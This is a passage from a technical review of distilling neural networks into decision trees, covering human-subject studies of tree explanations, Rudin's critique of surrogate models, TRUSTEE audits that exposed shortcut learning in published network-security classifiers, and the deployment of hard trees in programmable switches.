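The reduced tree kept nearly all of the soft tree's performance on the pole task and most of it on the wildfire task, but it failed at landing the spacecraft. On that task, the reduced tree was readable but no longer described the soft tree well.

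### Tests with human readers

The most detailed test of distilled trees used hard surrogates. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about a 31-node tree and a rule list (a series of if-then-else lines). Both described the same random forest for predicting diabetes risk. The students had to say, for example, whether otherwise healthy patients over a certain age were at high risk, and which patients a stop-smoking programme should target.

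The students answered more accurately with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger than the rule list. On a question about which parts of the model applied to a particular group of patients, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list. In a second test, on a program that balanced a pole, the difference between a 15-node tree and a set of rules was not significant.

A correct answer about a surrogate is useful only if it also holds for the teacher. The researchers could compute the forest's answer for four of the five diabetes questions. The tree's answers matched all four, and the rule list's matched three. This is encouraging, but four questions are a small sample, and the forest was a weak classifier, with an F1 score of 0.24.

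The tree also revealed a likely shortcut. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it classified those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor in the past year and received advice on preventing diabetes. Patients without such a diagnosis may not have known they were at risk. The pattern was present in both the data and the forest, but a standard ranking of the forest's features didn't show it because none of these diagnoses was in the top 40.

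Silva and colleagues asked 15 people to work out what a controller would do in five situations. Each participant used a list of rules, a simplified neural network, and a hard tree made from a soft one. They rated the tree and the list as easier to interpret and use than the network, and finished faster with them. The analysis covers ratings and times, but not how many predictions were correct. The task was also simple, since the controller only had to balance a pole.

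The explanation people find easiest to use may not be the one that best helps them understand a program. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a study of 231 participants recruited online, who predicted a program's decisions more accurately from trees than from written explanations but preferred the written ones. People with more computer-science experience were more inclined towards trees, so results from graduate students may not apply to everyone who has to use a classifier.

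*ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which 50 people inferred a tree's moves in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The tree played better than the learned policy, so the two must have behaved differently in some situations. A participant could therefore predict the tree's move correctly and still be wrong about what the policy would do.

No study appears to have measured whether people can predict or correct a soft tree's decisions by reading its filters. Frosst and Hinton did not test any readers, and Silva and colleagues converted their soft trees to hard ones before showing them to anyone.

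### Neural-backed trees and misplaced trust

Wan and colleagues surveyed people about neural-backed trees that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared the trees' explanations with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a network's prediction. In the first survey, each person saw three images and had to pick the one the model had misclassified. People gave 237 correct responses out of 600 when they saw all but the last of the tree's decisions, compared with 87 when they saw saliency maps and class probabilities.

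Random guessing would give about 200 correct responses, so the tree's explanations helped only modestly. The saliency maps seem to have misled people, which makes the tree look better by comparison. Wan and colleagues point out that about 37% of the tree's errors occurred at the final decision, which the survey hid.

Saliency maps are also a weak standard of comparison. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) reports a randomised trial of explanations that highlight pixels. Neither accurate nor faulty explanations significantly affected people's accuracy, trust or understanding of the model.

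In another survey, people classified very blurry images after seeing the tree's prediction with its decisions and the original network's prediction with a saliency map. Only the tree was right in 30% of cases, only the network in another 30%, and neither in the remaining 40%. People agreed with the tree in 52% of responses and with the network in 28%. Wan and colleagues count this as improved trust, but the extra trust was unwarranted because the tree was no more accurate than the network on these images.

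People classified 42.5% of images correctly when they saw two predictions with explanations, compared with 27.2% without this help. The explanations may not have caused the improvement, because the predictions alone narrowed the choice from ten classes to two. A group that saw only the predictions would have shown how much the explanations added.

The third survey showed people images on which the two models agreed and asked which model's explanation they trusted more. Of the 374 respondents who chose one, 65.9% preferred the tree's. When both models were wrong, the share rose to 73.5%. A security analyst instead needs an explanation that becomes less convincing when the classifier is wrong.

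In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts considered whether they would trust the same black-box model enough to deploy it. Those who saw its inner workings, or an explanation that included race and gender, were unwilling to deploy it. Whether the others trusted it depended on which explanation they saw.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should train interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. She says an explanatory model cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and the user doesn't know which ones.

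The exact trees of Chang and colleagues complicate the first step of this argument, because they have perfect fidelity but can be far too large to read. Rudin's warning usually still applies to a surrogate small enough to read.

A small loss of fidelity can matter a great deal, so fidelity alone may not show whether a tree can replace the original model. Bastani and colleagues extracted two hard trees from a controller that balanced a pole and scored 200. One tree agreed with the controller on 86.8% of test cases and scored 190.0 when it took over. The other agreed on 83.8% and scored only 35.6.

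Rudin also argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race directly. A surrogate tree can mislead an analyst in the same way, for example by testing packet counts when the detector uses connection length.

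As an alternative, Rudin proposes searching directly for the model with the best balance of error and size. CART minimises a similar score when pruning, but it considers only cut-down versions of a tree grown greedily. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS, an algorithm by Rudin and colleagues, solves a version of this problem for rule lists. On data from Florida, it took less than a minute to find three rules based on age, sex and previous offences. The rules predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

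### Does the objection apply to a replacement tree?

When a distilled tree replaces the network, the tree is the model in use, so there is no second model for it to misrepresent. This answers the objection for a hard tree small enough to read. Rudin objects to organisations deploying black boxes, but she accepts their use during development, for example to find out what accuracy is achievable. A tree trained on a network's outputs can be deployed without the network.

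The reply is weaker for a soft tree. The tree's filters are exactly what the model computes, so they explain it faithfully, but a person may be unable to read their thousands of weights. Pictures of the filters may help with images, but for traffic or file features, a soft tree may simply replace one opaque model with another.

Neural-backed trees are also part of the model in use, but their tests depend on features that a network has learned. The reply does not apply to surrogates, including those of Jacobs and colleagues, because the teacher is still in use. Even a tree that replaces its teacher may be unsound, because it can copy the teacher's shortcuts, and a reader can spot them only if the tests are understandable.

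### Do some data need a teacher?

Defenders of distillation can also argue that on some data, trees trained directly perform too poorly to use. The best evidence is Frosst and Hinton's soft tree for MNIST, which made far fewer errors when trained with a neural network as its teacher. Rudin agrees that deep learning has a major advantage on images, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into such networks.

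The evidence from hard trees is weaker because Liu, Li, Biehler and their colleagues all compared distillation with CART. Rudin criticises CART for choosing splits greedily and says such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. The gains over CART therefore suggest that a teacher helps greedy training. Testing whether the teacher is necessary would require comparing a distilled tree with the best tree of the same size trained on the labels. Finding that tree is computationally hard, so the comparison may be impractical for large datasets with many features.

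Silva and colleagues found a case where copying did much worse than direct training. On the pole task, a hard tree fitted to the best model's actions scored 66.3 out of 500, while one derived from a soft tree trained without a teacher scored 499.5. The copying method may partly explain the low score. Bastani and colleagues' tree, which was trained on additional inputs labelled by its teacher, kept 95% of the teacher's score on a similar task.

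Many security classifiers use features with clear meanings, such as connection length or packet size. Rudin expects simple and complex models to perform about equally well on such data. She says she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, but her examples come from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Jacobs and colleagues take the opposite view for network security. Settling the disagreement would take a direct comparison on security data.

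### Different trees with the same answers

Trees fitted to different samples can agree on nearly every output and still use different tests. This is called instability, and correlated features are a common cause. Suppose connections with many bytes almost always have many packets. In one sample, a test on bytes leaves an impurity of 0.170 and a test on packets leaves 0.172, so CART chooses bytes. Changing a few examples could make it choose packets instead. The nodes below would then receive slightly different examples and might change too, but the two trees would still classify almost all connections alike.

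The number of samples and the way they are generated both affect stability. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* reports that up to 67% of corresponding nodes matched across repeated extractions, compared with at most 25% for an older method that generates few new examples deep in the tree. Nodes match only if their thresholds are identical, so tests at ages 50 and 51 count as different even though they mean nearly the same thing.

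Bastani and colleagues give an example of what survives such changes. They deliberately trained random forests on an invalid feature, the time until a patient's cancer returned, to predict whether it would return within 24 months. They extracted a seven-node tree for each of ten random divisions of the data. The invalid feature appeared in all ten trees, but at the root of only six. An auditor could safely conclude that the forests relied on it, but not that it always came first.

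A feature's absence is harder to interpret. In a similar experiment on student grades, gender appeared in seven of ten trees. The forests behind the other three still changed their predictions by 0.11 to 0.32 grade points, out of 20, depending on gender. Those three trees would have misled an auditor into thinking that gender played no role. But some of the variation between trees was real, because each came from a different forest and the forests depended on gender to different degrees.

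Rudin considers instability an advantage because when many trees are equally accurate, experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. This works for a replacement tree, because the chosen tree makes the decisions. For a surrogate, this is risky because the tree that makes most sense to an analyst may not use the teacher's features.

Instability in soft trees is harder to measure. Swapping a node's two subtrees and reversing the signs of its filter and bias leaves every output unchanged, so two trees that compute the same function can look different when drawn. Frosst and Hinton show only one tree for MNIST and one for Connect4, so it is not known whether the root of a retrained Connect4 tree would again separate edge games from centre games.

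## Audits of published security classifiers with extracted trees

Jacobs and colleagues developed TRUSTEE to find faults in security classifiers and designed it with the instability of extracted trees in mind. It produces a hard surrogate tree, which an expert searches for tests that make no sense for the task. The expert then checks any suspicion on the classifier itself.

### How TRUSTEE extracts a tree

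TRUSTEE needs a teacher that answers queries and a set of inputs, usually the teacher's training data. It labels every input with the teacher's answer and then grows trees in rounds. In each round, it

1. draws a random sample of the data and divides it into a training part and a test part,
2. grows a CART tree on the training part,
3. finds the test inputs on which the tree and the teacher disagree, and
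4. adds those inputs to the full dataset again, with the teacher's answers.

The fourth step duplicates the inputs that a tree gets wrong. If the dataset holds 100,000 connections and the first tree gets 90 of its test inputs wrong, the second round draws from 100,090 connections, which include those 90 twice. An input that many trees get wrong gains more copies, so CART gives it more weight when it chooses splits.

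After the last round, TRUSTEE keeps the tree with the highest fidelity. For teachers that output classes, fidelity is the tree's F1 score against the teacher's predictions. For teachers that output a number, it is R², which is 1 if the tree matches every output and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the teacher's average output.

The chosen tree can still have hundreds of nodes, so TRUSTEE prunes it, keeping only the k branches (paths from the root to a leaf) that the most inputs follow. Jacobs and colleagues argue that branches that few inputs follow mostly reflect peculiarities of the training data. Choosing k also lets the user decide in advance how much to read.

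TRUSTEE then repeats the whole procedure several times and returns the pruned tree that agrees most with the others. Suppose trees A and B give the same answer on 95% of inputs, A and C on 90%, and B and C on 80%. A's average agreement is 92.5%, B's is 87.5% and C's is 85%, so TRUSTEE returns A. This makes TRUSTEE less likely to return an unusual tree. But agreement is based on the trees' answers, not their tests, so selecting for it doesn't remove the instability that correlated features cause.

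Unlike TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues, TRUSTEE doesn't generate new inputs, so it never queries the teacher on impossible combinations of features. However, the tree describes the teacher's behavior only on data similar to those already collected.

Along with the tree, the user gets a "trust report" that supports three checks. If a handful of features separates nearly all the inputs, the teacher may have learned a shortcut, although the task may also be easy. The user can also remove the most important feature, retrain the teacher and extract another tree. If the teacher's accuracy hardly changes, the data probably contain many interchangeable clues. Finally, the report plots the values of each important feature, so an expert can judge whether real networks would produce them. These checks only raise suspicions, and to confirm one, the expert has to alter the data or collect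 new data and run the teacher again.

### Settings and ablations

Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting TRUSTEE with 50 rounds, using 30% of the data per sample, repeating the whole procedure ten times and keeping the ten largest branches. With these settings, TRUSTEE grows 500 trees, 50 in each repetition, to produce the final tree.

They tested the main design choices by changing them one at a time. Adding the student's mistakes to its training data made no difference for two teachers, whose trees had at most 7 and 47 nodes. For the third, whose trees had up to 1,491 nodes, it made the trees about 20% smaller and raised fidelity by 2–3%. Choosing the most accurate tree instead of the most faithful one changed little, because all three teachers were almost always right on their test data. The choice should matter more with a less accurate teacher.

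Pruning to the largest branches worked about as well as CART's own pruning. Both did slightly better than limiting the number of leaves when the target fidelity was 0.9 or more, and limiting depth did worst. The new method's main advantage is that a setting like "ten branches" is easier for users to understand than a penalty α.

To measure stability, Jacobs and colleagues ran TRUSTEE 50 times on the same teacher without the final comparison between trees. Most of the resulting trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the others on only about 80% of inputs. The researchers added the final comparison because a single run could have produced one of these.

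### Four audits

The paper describes four audits in detail. Two of the teachers were definitely neural networks.

| Task | Teacher | Neural network? | Tree's fidelity | How the teacher did in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising VPN traffic | Convolutional network | Yes | 1.00 | F1 fell from 0.955 to 0.398 when the first 128 bytes were altered |
| Recognising Heartbleed attacks | Random forest | No | 0.99 | Missed all 1,000 new attacks |
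| Intrusion detection (nPrintML) | Automatically selected model | Unclear | 0.99 | Average F1 of 0.282 on campus traffic |
| Detecting the Mirai botnet (Kitsune) | Ensemble of autoencoders | Yes | 0.99 | Anomaly score fell into the normal range when attack traffic was slowed |

### A perfect copy that uses different rules

The first teacher detects whether a network session runs through a VPN, an encrypted connection that hides what it carries. It uses each of the first 784 bytes of a recorded session as a feature. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%.

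TRUSTEE extracted a tree with only three splits, and the tree's output matched the network's on every test session. The root checks whether byte 49 is at most 17. Depending on the result, the tree then checks byte 43 or byte 47.

Jacobs and colleagues looked up these bytes in the recordings. The first 40 bytes contain information added by the recording software. In ordinary sessions, an Ethernet header with the hardware addresses of two machines starts at byte 40. About 90% of the VPN sessions have no Ethernet header, so their IP header starts there instead.

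| Byte | In most VPN sessions | In ordinary sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Part of the packet length | Fourth byte of the destination's hardware address |
| 47 | Part of the fragment offset | Second byte of the source's hardware address |
| 49 | Protocol number | Fourth byte of the source's hardware address |

The VPN sessions use only TCP and UDP, whose protocol numbers are 6 and 17, so they all pass the root's test. A byte of a hardware address can have any value from 0 to 255. Only two of the machines that produced the ordinary traffic happened to have a value of 17 or less in that position, and the test on byte 43 separates their traffic from the VPN sessions. The tree therefore separates the classes by how the files were recorded, which has nothing to do with VPNs.

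The network did not need the three bytes that the tree uses. Jacobs and colleagues changed those bytes in the VPN sessions to values typical of ordinary sessions. The tree's rules would misclassify every VPN session after this change, but the network's F1 score stayed the same.

| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
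| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

(The score of 0.955 on unaltered data is lower than the near-perfect results first published, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

Perfect fidelity on test data therefore doesn't show that a teacher uses the tree's rules. The missing Ethernet header shifts everything after it, so dozens of bytes differ between the classes. CART splits on only as many of them as it needs to separate the data, whereas a neural network can use all of them at once. The two models give the same answers as long as the bytes vary together, but changing only three of them makes the models disagree on nearly every VPN session.

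The tree was still useful because it showed which part of the input contained the problem. Altering longer and longer stretches of that part lowered the network's average recall to 0.555, hardly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The network evidently could not recognise VPN traffic from the other 656 bytes alone.

This last test is harder to interpret than the one with three bytes. The first 128 bytes also include genuine protocol information, and filling them with random values creates sessions unlike any in the training data. Part of the drop may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of shortcuts. A better test would be to record VPN and ordinary sessions in the same format and retrain the network on them.

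### A forest that had seen one kind of Heartbleed

In a Heartbleed attack, the attacker sends a server a short message but claims it is long. A vulnerable server pads its reply to the claimed length with whatever is in its memory, which may include passwords. The public dataset CIC-IDS-2017 contains examples of Heartbleed and 12 other attacks, with each example described by 78 features of a connection. Several studies had reported precision and recall above 99% on this dataset.

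Jacobs and colleagues reproduced these results with a random forest. They found only 3 Heartbleed examples in the test data, compared with 680,000 from one type of flooding attack, so they balanced the training data by repeating examples of the rare classes. Without balancing, pruning would also have removed a branch for such a rare attack from the tree, because TRUSTEE keeps the branches with the most inputs.

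The full tree had 899 nodes. Pruned to three branches, it recognised Heartbleed with a single test at the root, on the size of the largest packet the server sent back. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. Both values were unusually high because the attacker in the recordings had never closed the connection between messages. The tree also used the port number alone to identify password-guessing attempts, another likely shortcut.

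They then generated the 1,000 new attacks with the original attack tool, but closed each connection as soon as the server had leaked data. The forest missed all of them. The new attacks had reply packets of about the same size as the old ones, so the root of the extracted tree would probably still have caught them. As with the VPN network, a tree with nearly perfect fidelity to its teacher would probably have disagreed with it once the data changed. The forest must have relied on more than packet size, probably on the timing of the connection, since that is what changed.

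### Single bits that give away the attacker's computer

nPrintML turns the first five packets of a connection into 4,480 features, one for each bit of the packet headers, and gives missing bits the value −1. Software then selects and trains a model automatically. The documentation of Trustee, the published software for the method, names this teacher as an AutoGluon tabular predictor. AutoGluon can combine several types of model, so the teacher may or may not have included a neural network.

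On CIC-IDS-2017, the model had an F1 score of 0.999. The top of the extracted tree tests two bits of the "time to live" field, a counter that each router on a packet's route lowers by one. In this dataset, the attackers' machines were outside the network and the ordinary users' were inside. Most attacks came from a Linux machine, which starts the counter at 64, and the flooding attacks came from a Windows machine, which starts it at 128.

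One bit of the TTL could be enough to separate internal packets that have passed no router from packets that have passed one. The internal packets have a TTL of 64 (01000000) or 128 (10000000), and the third bit is 0 in both. After one router, the values are 63 (00111111) and 127 (01111111), and the third bit is 1. The second bit then distinguishes the Windows attacker from the Linux one. The tree tests these two bits, and neither measures whether a connection is an attack.

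Jacobs and colleagues tried removing the bits, deleting one prominent field after another and retraining the model each time, but this didn't help. Even when trained on only the optional part of the TCP header, the model had an F1 score of 0.990. The data had thousands of features and little variety in the traffic, so there was always another accidental difference that the model could use.

For validation, they recorded about 12 hours of traffic on the campus network of the University of California, Santa Barbara. The test set had 1,344 denial-of-service flows, 1,366 port scans and 1,337 flows that they labelled benign. The model's F1 scores were 0 for denial of service, 0.130 for port scans and 0.722 for benign traffic, an average of 0.282.

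The tree also helped explain the score for port scans. One of its tests checks whether a connection has a second packet, because most scans in the training data had only one. Most scans on the campus network had two.

The campus test is realistic, but its labels are imperfect. They came from Suricata, an intrusion detection system based mainly on rules, and a flow was labelled benign if Suricata raised no alert. Some of the model's apparent mistakes could therefore be Suricata's. But mislabelled flows are unlikely to explain why the model recognised none of the denial-of-service attacks.

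### An anomaly detector that counts packets

Kitsune is trained without examples of attacks. It consists of autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce their input. Because they are trained on normal traffic, they reproduce it well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so the reconstruction error serves as an anomaly score. Their input is 115 statistics about recent packets, calculated over five time windows.

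The test recording covers nine household devices and an infection with Mirai, malware that takes over such devices and uses them for attacks. Normal traffic scored up to 6.9 and attack traffic up to 14. Even when pruned to three branches, the extracted tree had an R² of 0.94, and both of its tests used the number of packets a device had recently sent. The network carried about six times as many packets per second during the attack as before it. Earlier critics had shown that a simple statistical rule could detect this attack almost as well as Kitsune.

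Jacobs and colleagues spread out the infected devices' requests to keep traffic below limits ranging from 10 to 90 packets per second. As the traffic rate fell, Kitsune's scores dropped to the range of normal activity. The change also produced unusually high scores for some harmless packets, probably because Kitsune's statistics mix all recent traffic together.

In this case the tree's rules did describe what the teacher responded to. The test is weaker evidence that Kitsune is a bad detector, because a slow infection differs less from normal traffic than a fast one and is harder to detect for any detector trained only on normal traffic. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that Kitsune might do well on other attacks if its training data were representative. Their result shows that the published success depended on an unrealistically noisy attack.

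### What one confirmed flaw proves

One confirmed flaw refutes the claim that a classifier has learned its task. The Heartbleed detector missed 1,000 attacks, which refutes the claim for that detector even if one distrusts decision trees. An audit that finds no flaws proves much less, because the teacher may rely on features that the tree doesn't test, pruning may have removed the branch that shows the flaw, or the expert may overlook it. Jacobs and colleagues state that the absence of visible flaws doesn't make a model trustworthy.

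We also can't infer from the audits how common such flaws are. Jacobs and colleagues could only examine models whose code and data were public, and they stress that their cases are in no way representative. Of the seven models they examined (including three described only in a technical report), three used the same dataset, CIC-IDS-2017, so its peculiarities count several times. A company's private detector may have been trained on better or worse data.

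Willinger, Gupta and colleagues, who include all of TRUSTEE's developers, wrote in a later essay, *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)* (2023), that the tool had proved especially good at refuting claims that a model works. They had also hoped that a tree might teach experts a legitimate detection strategy the experts didn't know, but they knew of no such case in networking.

Researchers can also use a flaw to collect better data. *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes a cycle in which researchers train a model, extract a tree, trace any suspicious test to a gap in the data, and record new traffic to fill it. For the Heartbleed detector, this would mean adding attacks that close their connections. The cycle removes the flaws that someone has found, but the paper makes clear that it doesn't guarantee the model will work elsewhere.

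### When the tree can't copy the detector

All four audits above started from trees with high fidelity. In *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2024) applied TRUSTEE to Kitsune and three newer detectors, HorusEye, ENIDrift and HELAD, but the extracted trees often did not reach high fidelity. All four detectors are neural networks built around autoencoders. The table gives R² for the full trees and for trees pruned to ten branches.

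| Detector | Mirai, full | Mirai, pruned | CIC-IDS-2017, full | CIC-IDS-2017, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.843 | 0.919 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | 0.000 | −0.956 | −0.018 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.929 | 0.530 |
| HELAD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A negative R² means that the tree predicts the detector's scores less accurately than a constant equal to their average. At −1.365, the tree's squared error is 2.4 times that of the constant. Kumar and Thing nevertheless list the features that the HorusEye and HELAD trees use most. Since those trees don't reproduce the detectors' scores, the lists aren't reliable evidence about the detectors.

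Even for Kitsune, R² was much lower than the 0.99 reported by Jacobs and colleagues, and the full tree had 133,377 nodes. The data may explain part of the difference. Jacobs and colleagues used equal numbers of normal and attack packets, and the two groups' scores were far apart, so a tree could reach a high R² just by separating them. In the complete recording, about 84% of the packets belong to the attack phase, so separating the groups raises R² less. Jacobs and colleagues also found packet counts at the top of the tree, whereas Kumar and Thing found mostly correlations between packet sizes.

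Kumar and Thing suspect that complex networks are harder for trees to copy. Some of their results may also reflect technical problems. ENIDrift's full tree on the Mirai data had only three leaves, so keeping the ten largest branches should have left it unchanged, yet pruning reduced it to a single leaf. HELAD's tree had 26,289 nodes and a fidelity of exactly zero. To make the detectors work with TRUSTEE, Kumar and Thing had to rewrite parts of their code, which could have affected the results.

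They also compared the trees with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to an individual prediction. For the inputs that follow one path of a tree, they calculated the share of the path's features that were also among SHAP's most important ones. Over three paths, this share averaged 0.381 for HorusEye, 0.167 for Kitsune and 0 for ENIDrift. SHAP needed too much memory and time to run on HELAD.

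The ranking of the detectors is doubtful. The three scores given for Kitsune are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.367, not 0.167, so Kitsune and HorusEye may be about level. HorusEye's tree is also the one with negative fidelity, so its agreement with SHAP isn't evidence that the tree is right. When features are correlated, a tree and SHAP may identify different ones as important without either being wrong. The comparison does show that an analyst could get quite different explanations of the same alarm from two standard tools.

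Kumar and Thing repeated the slowed-traffic test on all four detectors. Kitsune's scores fell clearly, HorusEye's fell less, HELAD's hardly changed, and the result for ENIDrift was inconclusive. This test doesn't need a tree, and for HELAD it gave useful information about the detector where the tree gave none. The tree helps in choosing which changes to try.

### Building a detector that a tree can match

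If complex networks are hard to copy, designers could choose simpler ones. *ExpIDS* (Kumar, Fok and Thing, 2025) builds an intrusion detector around one ordinary denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore deliberately corrupted inputs. Its training loss has no added term that rewards agreement with a tree, so any gain in fidelity comes from the choice of network.

On the Mirai data, the tree extracted from the single network had 85 nodes and a fidelity of 0.991. After pruning, fidelity was 0.964 for this tree, 0.721 for Kitsune and 0.709 for a version of ENIDrift made of several autoencoders. Without pruning, however, that version of ENIDrift reached 0.966, so a single network has a clear advantage only when the trees are pruned.

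The pruned tree for ExpIDS has a single test, a threshold on one traffic statistic, which reproduces nearly all the variation in the detector's score. Kumar and colleagues present this as a success, and it does make the detector easy to explain. But by TRUSTEE's logic, one test that explains almost everything may also indicate a shortcut, and the Mirai recording is known to contain an unrealistically noisy attack. Kumar and colleagues didn't repeat the slowed-traffic test on ExpIDS, so it isn't known whether the detector has Kitsune's weakness.

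The comparison of detection performance with Kitsune is mixed.

| Traffic | ExpIDS precision | ExpIDS recall | Kitsune precision | Kitsune recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2017, denial of service | 0.876 | 0.966 | 0.881 | 0.898 |
| Mirai | 0.940 | 0.876 | 0.836 | 1.000 |
| Fuzzing | 0.741 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.411 |
| SSDP flood | 0.835 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.378 |
| ARP interception | 0.854 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.380 |
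| SYN flood | 0.208 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.070 |

On the last four attacks, ExpIDS caught all the attack traffic, whereas Kitsune missed most of it but raised almost no false alarms. For SYN floods, about four out of five ExpIDS alarms were false, which is more than the marginal loss of precision that Kumar and colleagues describe. Changing either detector's alarm threshold would change its balance of missed attacks and false alarms, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the simpler network.

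The clearest drawback of ExpIDS is its speed. On one processor core, it handled 30 packets per second, including feature extraction and training, compared with 300 for Kitsune. The Mirai recording averages about 29 packets per second before the attack and more than 200 during it. ExpIDS could therefore just keep up with normal traffic from nine household devices, but would fall behind as soon as the attack began. Kumar and colleagues expect it to run faster on several cores.

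### Audits in 2026

Recent audits suggest that newer network datasets also contain shortcuts. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a forensic audit that found clues tied to IP addresses and timestamps in a modern benchmark for connected devices, and *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) looks for potential shortcut features in encrypted traffic. *UNAD+* (2026) builds the audit into the detector by fitting a surrogate tree to its random forest, so operators can see when the forest depends too heavily on a few features.

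The most detailed of the new tree-based audits, *Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026), examines a malware classifier. Mohammed and Zhang trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, to classify Windows programs without running them, and suspected that it recognised packing instead of malicious code. A packer compresses or encrypts a program without changing what it does. Software companies use packers to protect their code and malware authors use them to hide theirs, but in common datasets a much larger share of malware than of benign software is packed.

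Mohammed and Zhang varied this imbalance by building six datasets of about 8,800 programs, half of them malware. All the malware was packed, and the share of harmless programs that were packed rose from zero in the first dataset to 100% in the last. The presence of packing therefore separates the classes perfectly in the first dataset but cannot distinguish them in the last.

For each dataset, they trained the network five times on samples with little overlap and ran TRUSTEE on each trained network. An expert then located the most important features in the program files and judged what they represented. At least 85% of these features were traces of packing, file metadata or fragments of text unrelated to malicious behaviour. Such features dominated in all six datasets, so balancing the packed programs didn't make the network learn what malware does, and it apparently relied on other incidental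 clues instead.

This is plausible because each program had 56,526 features, about ten for every program in the training set, and many of them could separate the classes by chance. nPrintML had the same problem with its 4,480 bits.

The VPN case limits what one can conclude from these percentages. They describe the features that the extracted trees use, but a network can produce the same outputs as a tree while using other features. Inspecting a file shows what a feature means, but one has to change the feature and run the network again to find out whether the network depends on it.

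## Distilled trees used as the detector itself

In the audits above, the extracted tree only explained the detector, which stayed in use. A few researchers have instead replaced the detector with a distilled tree, which usually runs inside a network switch. The studies discussed here tested such trees in laboratories, where ordinary computers classified recorded traffic, and on testbeds, where real switches handled replayed or generated traffic. None reports results from production, meaning live traffic that an organisation depends on.

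### Why hard trees fit into switches

A programmable switch has a control plane, an ordinary processor that manages the switch, and a data plane, a specialised chip that forwards packets. A detector in the data plane can examine packets at line rate, the full speed of the link, while one on the control plane has to wait for the switch to send it the traffic.

The data plane passes each packet through a series of stages containing match-action tables. Each table compares values such as the port number with its entries and carries out the matching entry's action. *CyberSentinel* (Mittal, 2024) explains that a packet spends only a few nanoseconds in each stage. That leaves time for additions, bit shifts and memory accesses, but the chip does not support multiplication, division or floating-point numbers.

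A hard tree needs only comparisons. Suppose a tree first tests whether a burst of packets holds more than 4,095 bytes and, if not, whether the destination port is above 1,023. Each leaf becomes one row of a table:

| Bytes in burst | Destination port | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4,095 | 0–1,023 | Allow |
| 0–4,095 | 1,024 or more | Flag |
| 4,096 or more | Any | Flag |

The hardware can need more entries, depending on the thresholds. Switches often do such lookups in ternary memory, where each bit of an entry is 0, 1 or "ignore". Ports 0 to 1,023 all start with six zero bits, so one entry covers them. Ports 0 to 1,000 need seven entries because no single pattern matches exactly that range. A leaf with two such ranges may need 7 × 7 = 49 entries.

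This growth can make a tree unusable. *Towards Practical and Usable In-network Classification* (Zhu, Chen and Kim, 2025) reports that one earlier table layout would need more than 300 billion entries for a tree with only ten features. The paper's system, ACORN, gives each level of the tree its own stage. Each stage uses a table to look up the feature to test and the decisions made so far, then adds one bit to a code, 0 for left or 1 for right. An input that goes right, left and right gets the code 101, which a final table translates into a class.

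Because this layout uses more stages and an Intel Tofino 2 switch has fewer than two dozen, ACORN spreads large trees over several switches. It supports up to 60 features and 32 levels. Zhu and colleagues ran a prototype on real switch hardware. ACORN is only indirectly relevant to distillation. It takes a finished scikit-learn model as input, so in principle it could load a distilled hard tree as it would an ordinary one.

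The switch also has to calculate the features, such as the average packet size in a connection. According to *SpliDT* (Parvez, Zulfiqar and colleagues, 2025), existing designs are constrained because they must compute all of a tree's features upfront. The paper proposes dividing the tree into partitions.

### Why a soft tree is harder to fit

A soft tree's filters, sigmoids and path probabilities require more than comparisons. Of the arithmetic involved, the data plane directly supports only the addition.

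Zhu and colleagues faced a similar problem with support vector machines, which also classify by weighted sums. A single table listing every combination of four features, each with four decimal digits, would need (10⁴)⁴ = 10¹⁶ entries. ACORN instead uses one table per multiplication. Each table lists every possible value of one feature multiplied by a fixed weight, and the switch adds the products it looks up.

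With this method, a soft tree with four levels of inner nodes and eight features would need 15 × 8 = 120 multiplication tables. If each feature had 256 possible values, the tables would hold 30,720 entries, not counting any tables for the sigmoids and path probabilities. Frosst and Hinton's MNIST tree would need almost 200,000 multiplication tables. Freezing a soft tree, as Moayyedi and Yang do, removes the need to compute sigmoids and path probabilities because only the sign of each sum then matters, but the multiplications remain.

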